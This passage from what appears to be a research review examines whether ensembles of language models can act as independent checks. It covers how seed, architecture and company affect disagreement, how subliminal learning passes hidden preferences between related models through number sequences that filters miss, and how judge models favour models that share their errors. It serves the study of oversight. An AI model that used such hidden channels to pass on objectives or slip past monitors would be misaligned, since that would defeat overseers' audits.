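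This version of ALIGN never trained on ImageNet's labels and instead compares each photograph with written names for the classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested ALIGN with an output layer fitted to the ImageNet labels, which raised its accuracy to 84.7%. It and the base model were then both wrong about 3.1 times as often as expected by chance. The small amount of training on the same labels may have made its errors more like the base model's. Another possible reason is that a more accurate model gets only the hardest images wrong.

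The models also specialized. A version of CLIP about as accurate as the base model did better on man-made objects, while the base model did better on animals and other natural subjects. When only one of the two was right, it tended to be the more confident one, so simple averaging often picked the right answer. Models with different architectures specialized too, but not in any recognizable group of classes. Two models that differed only in seed barely specialized.

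A weaker model can therefore still be a useful member of an ensemble. Pooling the base model with a version of CLIP that was right on only 63.3% of images raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. Adding only models below 77.5% accuracy to a model with 82.9% produced an ensemble with 86.7%.

Kornblith, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Loss Function for Image Classification?*, found that ensembles of classifiers trained with different loss functions did little better than ensembles whose members all used the same loss. All of those losses score predictions of the same labels, so switching between them changes the training much less than learning from image-text pairs does. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, found that the choice of pretraining was a good source of diversity when fine-tuning networks on a new task with few examples.

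### Starting parameters or data order

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested whether the members of a language-model ensemble need both different starting parameters and a different data order. In their main experiments, they trained each 300-million-parameter model for many passes over 200 million tokens of web text. They pooled the members' predictions by averaging their logarithms.

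Changing only the starting parameters or only the data order gave most of the benefit of changing both. This agrees with the results for the byte-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, where data order had a small extra effect.

Ensembling reduced the loss substantially, from 3.57 for the best single model to 3.32 for an ensemble of eight. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single model trained on the same text would reach only 3.43, however large they made it. To explain the result, they point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li about data containing several features, each enough to classify most examples. According to the theory, a single network tends to learn only one of these features, and separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. If the theory is right, a new seed could expose a fault that comes from relying on one feature by chance, but not a fault that every feature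 in the data encourages.

The best settings for a member of a large ensemble differed from the best settings for a single model. Training each member for more passes through the data, with a weaker penalty on large parameters, lowered the estimated loss of an infinitely large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. Each member overfitted its training text, but averaging the members removed much of the resulting error. An auditor might not want such members, because some of their disagreement would be noise from overfitting and would cause false alarms.

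In another test, all the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Kim and colleagues continued its pretraining on four billion tokens of mathematical text. One continued copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and eight copies pooled averaged 40.6%. Late branching can therefore improve accuracy, but the test included no separately pretrained ensemble to show how much more separate pretraining would add.

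The models behind these results were trained on unusually little data, less than one token of distinct text per parameter. Commercial models are usually trained on far more, so their seeds may matter less. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the spread among their byte-level models changed little once each had been trained on more than 25 bytes per parameter, so more text does not necessarily remove the disagreement.

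### Public families of language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the spread of public language models on web text from August 2026. Four of the families contain models that differ only in their seed. One is Pythia, and two more come from DataDecide, a set of models trained on various corpora. One of the DataDecide families was trained on C4, a corpus of cleaned web text, and the other on Dolma, which mixes web text with books, code and other sources. The fourth family is Delphi, whose models have up to 9.7 billion parameters and were trained on web text, code and mathematics.

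The fifth comparison pairs Qwen 2.5 models with Qwen 3 models of similar size. The two generations differ in training data, training procedure and some design details. The table gives the fitted spread at one billion parameters, converted to thousandths of a bit per byte, and how much that spread falls when the models are ten times larger.

| Ensemble | Members differ in | Spread at one billion parameters | Fall per tenfold increase in size |
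|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Seed | 39.0 | 27% |
| DataDecide, C4 | Seed | 31.2 | 31% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | Seed | 29.9 | 30% |
| Delphi | Seed | 35.9 | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 | Generation | 41.7 | 24% |

The Qwen pairs disagree most, but only 7% more than Pythia, whose figure is extrapolated from a line fitted to models of up to 405 million parameters. The four seed families differ from one another about as much as they differ from the Qwen pairs. At ten billion parameters, the fitted Qwen spread is about 40% larger than Delphi's. But two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, labeled as differing only in seed, disagreed slightly more than the Qwen line predicts at that size. Nobody has released several seeds of one Qwen model, so the table cannot show how much of the Qwen disagreement comes from the change of generation.

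In the available comparisons, changing the corpus shared by all members of an ensemble had little effect on how much seeds disagree. At the four sizes that both DataDecide families cover, the Dolma models had a spread only 2% to 5% lower than the C4 models. These comparisons do not show what happens when one member is trained on C4 and another on Dolma.

Other DataDecide ensembles combine models from five training recipes that differ slightly in procedure or corpus. A line fitted to both these and the seed ensembles gives a spread of 30.1 at one billion parameters, which is between the two values for seeds alone. Small recipe changes therefore do not seem to add much to the spread, although the joint fit could hide a modest effect.

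There is less evidence on architecture. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired a dense Qwen 2.5 model with a mixture-of-experts Qwen 3 model, and a dense Gemma 4 model from Google with a mixture-of-experts one. They did not fit a separate law because they had only one pair from each family, and the Qwen pair again differs in generation as well as architecture.

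They did not compare any transformer with a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, or with a diffusion language model, which fills in or corrects many tokens over repeated passes. The image results are weak evidence that such pairs would disagree more. Among the 17 new architectures, a vision transformer had the largest inconsistency with the base model, 14.7%, and its design differs from the base model's more than most of the others do.

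Comparisons are scarce partly because computing a spread requires the members' probabilities for the same set of possible next tokens, and models from different developers usually divide text into tokens differently. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore chose pairs whose token lists could be aligned, which favors models with a common origin.

### What the disagreement reveals

Even when models are trained from separate seeds, their disagreement does not reveal most of their avoidable error. In the public seed ensembles, disagreement accounted for 5% to 15% of a typical member's avoidable error, with larger models at the upper end. The exact share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is.

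Disagreement can still indicate which predictions are bad. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far the members' predictions were from it at each position in the text. For the largest models in each seed family they tested, disagreement explained 27% to 35% of the variation in this distance. For the largest Qwen pair, it explained 54%, while a single member's uncertainty explained 10%. Disagreement among Gleave and Irving's fine-tuned reward models explained at most 13% of the variation in their error.

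The Qwen figure probably makes the pair look better than it is. The test used the largest Qwen 2.5 model as the ground truth. That model very likely shares some errors with both members of the pair, and the test does not count errors that all three models make.

The spread of a seed ensemble also depends on the text, and could be several times higher on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes in written notation and formal mathematical proofs than on web text. An auditor who can change only the seed might therefore learn more from unfamiliar inputs than from additional ordinary ones. However, models can disagree on unfamiliar inputs simply because they are all poor at them.

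### Do differently built models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even across architectures and between image and text models. They propose that this happens because the networks all learn about the same world, and because fewer representations can handle all the tasks a more capable model must perform. If they are right, an ensemble of strong models with different designs would become less diverse as the models improve, so changing the recipe might help less.

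Earlier results on image classifiers supported the same conclusion. According to Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, Mania and colleagues found in 2019 that accurate models rarely made mistakes on images that less accurate models got right. This suggested that better models learn everything weaker ones do and more, and that all of them share similar biases.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this by combining the internal features of two models. They ranked the features to favor variety and trained a simple classifier on the top ones, adding more until the classifier reached 76% accuracy on ImageNet. If the second model had learned the same things as the base model, its features would mostly have duplicated the base model's. Pairs that differed only in seed needed 2,304 features on average, pairs with different hyperparameters 2,057, pairs with different architectures 1,392, and pairs with different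 datasets 512. The models had learned overlapping sets of features, and neither set contained the other.

This counts against full convergence among the models of 2021, but those models were small by current standards, and the hypothesis is about what happens as models grow. Training on image-text pairs has also become common since then, so the ensemble members that looked most unusual in 2021 would now resemble many other models.

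Networks with similar representations do not necessarily make similar mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the base model with six others, using a standard score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs internally. The score was poorly correlated with how often the models erred on the same images, so converging representations are weak evidence about whether models share faults. Yang and Park's small transformers showed that similar predictions on ordinary text are not a reliable guide to shared faults either.

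The laws fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that language models' predictions converge as the models grow, since the spread falls in every family. But the error left after pooling falls faster. For the Qwen pairs, a tenfold increase in size lowers the spread by 24% and the remaining error by about 47%. Much of the convergence would then be toward correct predictions, which is harmless, and disagreement would account for a growing share of the remaining error.

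That conclusion depends on how much of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which nobody knows exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the true value were below a threshold of about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the model family, the share of error that shows up as disagreement would instead shrink as models get larger.

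For hidden objectives, why the models converge matters more than how much they converge. If an objective comes from the training text, changing the seed or architecture offers little protection, because every capable network will have learned from similar human writing. Changing the corpus could help only if the new one lacked the text that produced the objective, and two large collections of web text are unlikely to differ that much.

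## Hidden preferences passed between related models

Ensemble members can also come to share a trait after their training histories separate, if one of them learns from text that another wrote. Developers often train models this way through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. This is usually cheaper than collecting good examples by other means. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the training text has nothing to do with that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in 2026. The trait passes more or less strongly depending on how closely the two models are related, so the effect also gives a rough measure of how closely related ensemble members are.

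### A preference hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original procedure. Researchers give a teacher language model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and ask it to continue sequences of numbers like 845, 778, 982. They remove any output that mentions the trait, then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than before, sometimes with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

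Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had another language model inspect the teachers' outputs, but it could not identify the trait. Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

### Why a shared start should matter

Cloud and colleagues explained this failure with an argument about gradients, which give the direction in which training moves a network's parameters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work out a version of it for a small network. Suppose teacher and student both start from parameters $\theta_0$. Let $g$ be the gradient of a loss that measures the trait, for instance one that is low when the model names cats. The teacher takes one small step toward the trait, with learning rate $\eta_T$, and ends at

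$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta_T\, g.$$

This step also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. If the matrix $J$ records how each of those outputs responds to each parameter, the change is about $-\eta_T J g$. The student then takes a step, with learning rate $\eta$, to match the teacher's unrelated outputs. With a squared-error loss, that step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\eta_T\, J^{\top} J g,$$

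and it changes the student's own trait loss by about

$$g^{\top}\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\eta_T\, \lVert Jg \rVert^2.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's trait loss falls or stays where it is, although its training data never mentioned cats.

If the student starts from different parameters from the teacher, it has its own gradient $g'$ and its own matrix $J'$. The part of its step that comes from the teacher's trait changes its trait loss by $-\eta\,\eta_T\,(J'g')\cdot(Jg)$, which can have either sign. Suppose there are two unrelated outputs, with $Jg = (2, 1)$. With a shared start, the dot product is $4 + 1 = 5$, and the trait loss falls. If $J'g'$ is $(-1, 1)$, the dot product is $-2 + 1 = -1$, and the trait loss rises slightly.

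For a language model, the shared starting point in this argument is usually the finished pretrained checkpoint, because the teacher acquires its preference only after pretraining. Two models that began pretraining from the same random parameters but finished it separately do not share a starting point in this sense.

The argument also covers only a single small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it holds over a full training run. Their teacher was a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones that were left out of the training loss. The student started from the teacher's initial random parameters and learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of noise. Across 100 seeds, it classified 55% of real digits correctly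 on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student's gradient pointed slightly toward the digit task on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the gradient that pointed toward the digit task, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment therefore accounted for nearly all the transfer in this network.

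Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that models with a shared start can pass on preferences through accidental connections in their parameters. An instruction to love cats might change the numbers a model generates for a meaningful reason, such as the saying that cats have nine lives. It might also change them through accidental connections, which only a network with the same connections could trace back to cats. To test this, they added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the transfer if the connections were meaningful, but it made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They don't claim that accidental connections are the only channel. If such connections carry most of the signal, though, separate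 pretraining should block most of it, since each run forms different ones.

### Conflicting results between model families

Experiments with unrelated models have had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between a Qwen model and OLMo, an openly published language model, and found no transfer. For example, students of the OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training.

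*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer between model families, using a million number sequences generated by a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap between the students.

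Abilities may pass between related models as preferences do. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gave a Qwen teacher extra training at counting letters, then trained students on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base model became better at counting. Nvidia's Nemotron, a student from another family, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting letters.

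In all of these comparisons, the two families differ in everything at once, so the results cannot show which shared property matters. Researchers can isolate the effect of starting parameters in a small network. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a toy student network learned nothing from a teacher with different random starting parameters, as a calculation made before training had predicted. That clean separation did not hold in the paper's larger-scale tests.

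### Changing one part of pretraining at a time

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. It varied the starting parameters, data order, corpus, model size and architecture, using Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters and DataDecide models with about a billion parameters and the OLMo design.

These models have had no chat training, so the team adapted the procedure. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They trained a student on 10,000 of the resulting sequences and measured the average probability it gave to the animal across 50 new sentences. For each student, they also trained a matched control on numbers that the teacher's base model generated before it acquired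 the preference. The gain is the student's probability minus the control's, in percentage points.

Three public Pythia models are labeled as having new starting parameters but the original data order. Their first saved checkpoints differ from the original Pythia model's, but at the next checkpoint their parameters are identical to the original's, so the new starting parameters were evidently overwritten. Tang and colleagues therefore trained two new models with starting parameters that really differed.

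They also retrained the original model with the same seed and data order, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. Transfer between the original and this rerun was only about as strong as between two models with different data orders. Small rounding differences probably built up during training, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that changing a single parameter at the start can lead training to a different solution. A builder who wants to know how closely two models are related should therefore check their early checkpoints, if the developer has released them, instead of relying on the label or the seed.

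### Counting exceedances

Transfer between unrelated models is weak and depends on the training settings, so most runs show none, and an average over all runs could hide the few where it occurs. Tang and colleagues therefore count exceedances, which are students whose probability for the animal is higher than that of every control student for the same pair of base models and the same animal.

Some students will exceed the best control by luck. Suppose a pair of base models has ten teachers and 30 student training recipes, giving 300 students and 30 controls, one per recipe. If the teachers' preferences had no effect, the controls would be 30 random members of a group of 330, and about ten students would exceed the best control.

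The team used a permutation test to estimate how many exceedances would occur by chance. For each recipe, they picked at random which run to call the control, recounted the exceedances, and repeated this 20,000 times. With new starting parameters and a new data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students were exceedances. About 5% of shuffles gave more than 586, and none reached 5,010. Transfer between these separately pretrained models is therefore real, even though more than 80% of their students were not exceedances.

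The table gives the share of students that were exceedances and the gains among those students only.

| Teacher and student | Exceedances (% of students) | Median gain (points) | 95th percentile of gains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160 million parameters** | | | |
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Same starting parameters, new data order | 47 | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| New starting parameters, same data order | 16 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
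| New starting parameters and data order | 19 | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| **OLMo, 1 billion parameters** | | | |
| Same model | 86 | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| Same starting parameters, new corpus | 37 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| New starting parameters, same corpus | 48 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| New starting parameters and corpus | 37 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
| Pythia 160 million and Pythia 410 million | 18 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
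| Pythia 160 million and OLMo 1 billion | 14 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

The medians understate the differences because they cover nearly all the students in the first row but only about the most successful fifth in rows such as the fourth. The same-model advantage is also consistent. Tang and colleagues made 72 comparisons in which the same Pythia teachers taught one student that shared their base model and one that didn't. In 70 of them, the same-model student gained more at every point in training that they checked.

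The difference between 1.9 and 0.8 in the Pythia rows means little, because the mix of dogs, cats, lions and pigs differs between rows and dogs transfer best. For dogs alone, the four medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6, which reverses the order of the last two. A direct test found no significant difference in average gain between those two. The Pythia results therefore show three levels of kinship: the same finished checkpoint, the same starting parameters, and different starting parameters. They show no clear benefit from a shared data order.

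In the OLMo rows, the same-model median is three to four and a half times the others, and the other three conditions do not differ significantly from one another. Sharing starting parameters did not detectably help when the corpora differed. The experiment used three corpora and one animal, the elephant, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Models of different sizes cannot share starting parameters, but a preference still passed in both directions between the two Pythia sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers with similar vocabularies, so the last row of the table is a weak test of whether architecture matters, and it does not test transfer to a model with a very different design.

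In the earlier measurements, changing the data order made models disagree on ordinary text almost as much as changing the starting parameters did. But subliminal transfer is still several times stronger between Pythia models that share starting parameters than between those that don't, at least for a preference for dogs. Changing the starting parameters adds no expense to a new pretraining run, so a builder may as well change them along with the data order.

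### When the student learns from probabilities

Whether the teacher and student were related mattered much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of from numbers it generated. The student continues passages of ordinary text, and at every position it moves its predictions toward the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Tang and colleagues trained these teachers on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how beloved an animal is. They left out any continuation that mentioned animals, so the text the students learned from almost never referred to the preference.

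One experiment paired ten Pythia models as teacher and student in all 100 combinations, for two animals, bears and lions. Every student's preference for the animal increased more than its control's, and pairs built from the same model showed no advantage. Between models of different sizes and families, the preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

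This probably happens because the teacher's probabilities reveal the preference. A teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even when the text is about something else, and the student learns to do the same. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing the names of ten animals from the calculation sharply reduced transfer within one model. It almost eliminated transfer between the two sizes of Pythia, which the team tested in only one direction. Most of what transfers between unrelated models this way therefore seems to be an ordinary association that both share, while some of what transfers within one model is more deeply hidden.

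Part of the signal in number sequences may also be easy to read. The team took sequences from the base model, which lacked the preference, and replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. Students that shared the teacher's Pythia model still gained 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the teacher's own sequences. For OLMo, the figure was 5% to 36%, so these frequencies carry less of the signal there.

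### What transfer measures

Transfer measures how one network's parameters respond to training on another network's outputs, not whether the two networks share goals. In these experiments, researchers plant the preference in the teacher, and the student acquires it only by training on the teacher's data. Transfer could be low between two models that each acquired the same hidden objective from their training text, and high between two copies of one checkpoint that have different objectives.

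Even the preference passes imperfectly. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. When asked which animal they love, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. They had mostly picked up the topic of cats, not the teacher's attitude toward them. The attitude did pass for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

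A student can also shift more toward a related trait than toward the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 possible answers for each teacher in students built from the same base model as the teacher. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The table of exceedances counts only the teacher's own animal, so it can miss part of what a student picked up.

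Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, so it is not a true distance. In the experiments with teachers' probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference for bears to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but learned little from any of them. With number sequences, the OLMo model pretrained on C4 passed on a preference well, while the one pretrained on Dolma acquired one well.

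Tang and colleagues traced these two abilities through pretraining by using 13 checkpoints of one run as both teachers and students, in every combination. The product of one number for the teacher checkpoint and one for the student checkpoint explained 85–97% of the variation in transfer. Adding a term for how close together the two checkpoints were raised this to 95–98%. Weak transfer may therefore mean only that one of the models is a poor teacher or a poor student. Anyone using transfer to judge how closely related two models are should test both directions and compare the results with each model's transfer to a copy of itself. None of the team's pairs shared only the first part of a pretraining run, so it is unclear how closely related models would remain if they branched partway through.

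These models are small, with at most about a billion parameters in the number experiments and 6.9 billion in the experiments with probabilities. The planted traits are harmless preferences for animals, trees and colors. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long student training that damaged the student's general language ability. The medians for unrelated models may therefore be higher than ordinary distillation would produce, although some transfer was detectable after much shorter training.

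### Ensemble members that learn from one another

The members of an ensemble can become less independent if one of them generates training data for the others. Suppose each of five members independently has a 5% chance of developing the same hidden objective. The chance that all five have it, and so never disagree about it, is $0.05^5$, or about 0.00003%. Now suppose one member writes fine-tuning data for the other four, and any hidden objective it has passes to each of them with 80% probability. The chance that all five share the objective rises to about 2%. With only a 10% probability of passing, the chance that all five share it is about 0.002%.

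These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured how often a real hidden objective would pass between models this way. But the contrast is like the one between the first and fourth rows of the table. Copies of one checkpoint are the most likely to pick up one another's traits, and separate pretraining makes this much rarer without ruling it out. Separate pretraining helps less if members learn from one another's output probabilities, since those carried preferences between unrelated models as well.

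Reading the training data is a poor safeguard, because the traits pass through sequences that contain only numbers. Ordinary prose may transmit even more. According to Tang and colleagues, other researchers have passed preferences between model families through natural-language text, even after filtering it. A model outside the ensemble that writes training data for every member could also influence them all, and companies that train on one another's outputs may create such a link unintentionally. Distillation can accidentally do something similar to what Yang and Park did on purpose when they copied one run's internal representation into another to improve it.

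A builder can avoid much of this by keeping members' outputs, especially their probabilities, out of one another's training data. Later fine-tuning may not erase an inherited trait. Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept value biases from pretraining through extensive preference training. If members have already learned from one another, an auditor can compare them with checkpoints saved beforehand, when a trait unique to one member would still have made it disagree with the others.

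## Models built by separate organizations

A builder who trains every member of an ensemble can keep their outputs out of one another's training data, but one who uses models from separate organizations cannot, because each organization makes its own training choices and publishes only some of them. However, the builder does not have to pretrain anything, and gets members that different people made with different code and different rewards. Researchers can check whether these members also make different mistakes, because some public leaderboards keep every model's answers to the same test questions.

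### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed three sets of model answers. The first, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, the team had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fit each of 30 job descriptions, and labeled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

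Error agreement on the leaderboards is how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, where questions have four options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. When two HELM models both got a question wrong, an auditor comparing their answers would see no disagreement about three times in five.

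For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their résumé ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because subtracting the same human rating from both makes the differences move together even if the models have nothing else in common.

Some pairs behaved almost like a single model. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors, unsurprisingly, since one appears to be a version of the other that also reads images. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Someone who put both in an ensemble because they came from separate companies would have gained almost no independent check on these questions.

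### Company, architecture and accuracy

To find out what makes two models agree, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much each shared feature adds to error agreement when the others stay fixed. For HELM the result is

$$\text{agreement} \approx 0.602 + 0.022\,s + 0.055\,a_1 + 0.054\,a_2 + 0.026\,a_1 a_2,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the same company built both models and 0 otherwise, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies in standard deviations from the average. Two average models from one company would agree on 62.4% of their joint errors. Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on 73.7%. On HELM, then, the accuracy of the models matters much more than whether one company built both.

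On Hugging Face, by contrast, a shared company adds 6.6 percentage points, a shared base architecture 7.6, and raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation 5.0. Many models on that leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of other models, so the architecture figure probably partly reflects shared ancestry. The regressions explain between a third and three fifths of the variation among pairs.

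The team also simulated a job market to see the effect of such agreement. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms ranked the applicants with 20 different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but the gap shows that the number of models is a poor measure of the number of separate judgments.

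### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Accurate models agree often because both are usually right, and a good measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built one called CAPA. Suppose each model gives a probability to every option. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Then

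$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If both models give the right option an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is $0.36 + 0.16/3$, or 0.413. An observed agreement of 0.53 gives a similarity of 0.20. A similarity of zero means the models agree as often as unrelated ones would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

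"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied its similarity measure, CAPA, to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. It sorted them into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. CAPA uses the probabilities models give to each answer, so two identical but unsure models score well below 1, and part of the rise could come from better models being more confident. But a version that used only each model's top answer showed much the same trend.

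The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which get extra training on examples of requests and good answers, than among base models, which get only pretraining. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar data for the extra training. They also tested whether a different architecture helps by comparing two Falcon models, one a transformer and the other built on Mamba, a state-space design, with models from other companies. The table gives CAPA for each kind of pair.

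| Version | Other company's model | Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | Falcon Mamba and other company's transformer | Falcon transformer and other company's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Base | Mistral 7B | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.111 | 0.067 | 0.173 |
| Instruction-tuned | Mistral 7B | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.158 |

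Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and fine-tuning, since the two Falcon base models are the most alike in their rows of the table. But the table also suggests that changing the architecture can make models from separate companies more diverse. In all four rows, changing both the company and the architecture gave less than half the similarity of changing only the company. This evidence comes from a single Mamba design, though, and instruction tuning multiplied the similarity between companies' models by four to seven. Much of the similarity between finished commercial models may therefore come from fine-tuning.

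Similarity matters in practice because builders often use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-form answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers corrected for each judged model's accuracy. For example, Alibaba's largest Qwen 2.5 model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers on HELM as the key for grading others, weaker models got inflated scores because the key contained many of the same errors.

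### Shared faults or hard questions

Both papers compare models with a baseline in which every question is equally hard. But questions vary in difficulty, and by Eckhardt and Lee's formula, that variation alone makes unrelated models fail together more often than one would expect from their accuracies.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the leaderboard data with this in mind. Garg had also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues. They used a model from educational testing in which the probability that language model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

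$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the ability of the language model, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. They counted each answer option as an item, so the fit could also allow for wrong options that attract nearly everyone. They then measured how far the models' errors still moved together after subtracting these predictions. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

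This is not conclusive, because the fit estimates how hard each question is from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models looked independent of one another because the fit had labeled every question they missed as hard. As they added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions, OpenAI's models began to look alike. If all the models on a leaderboard shared a weakness, the analysis would treat it as a set of hard questions.

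They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can always explain away agreement between models. Such a baseline can give each question a hidden variable that lists which models will get it right. Given this list, each model's result is fixed, so the models are trivially independent, whatever their real relationship. How closely related the models appear therefore depends on how flexible the researcher allows the baseline to be.

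An auditor counting joint failures can ignore this dispute, because a security hole that every model misses counts the same whether the code was confusing or the models reviewing it were related. The dispute matters more for hidden objectives. If models from separate companies agree mostly because some questions are hard, their agreement on ordinary tests is poor evidence that they would share an unintended goal.

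### Newer models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten tests. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong, and subtracted the share expected by chance. To calculate chance, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often models tend to choose each wrong answer, which Kim and colleagues had not done. But they also used each model's overall error rate, so questions that were hard for both models could still raise the result.

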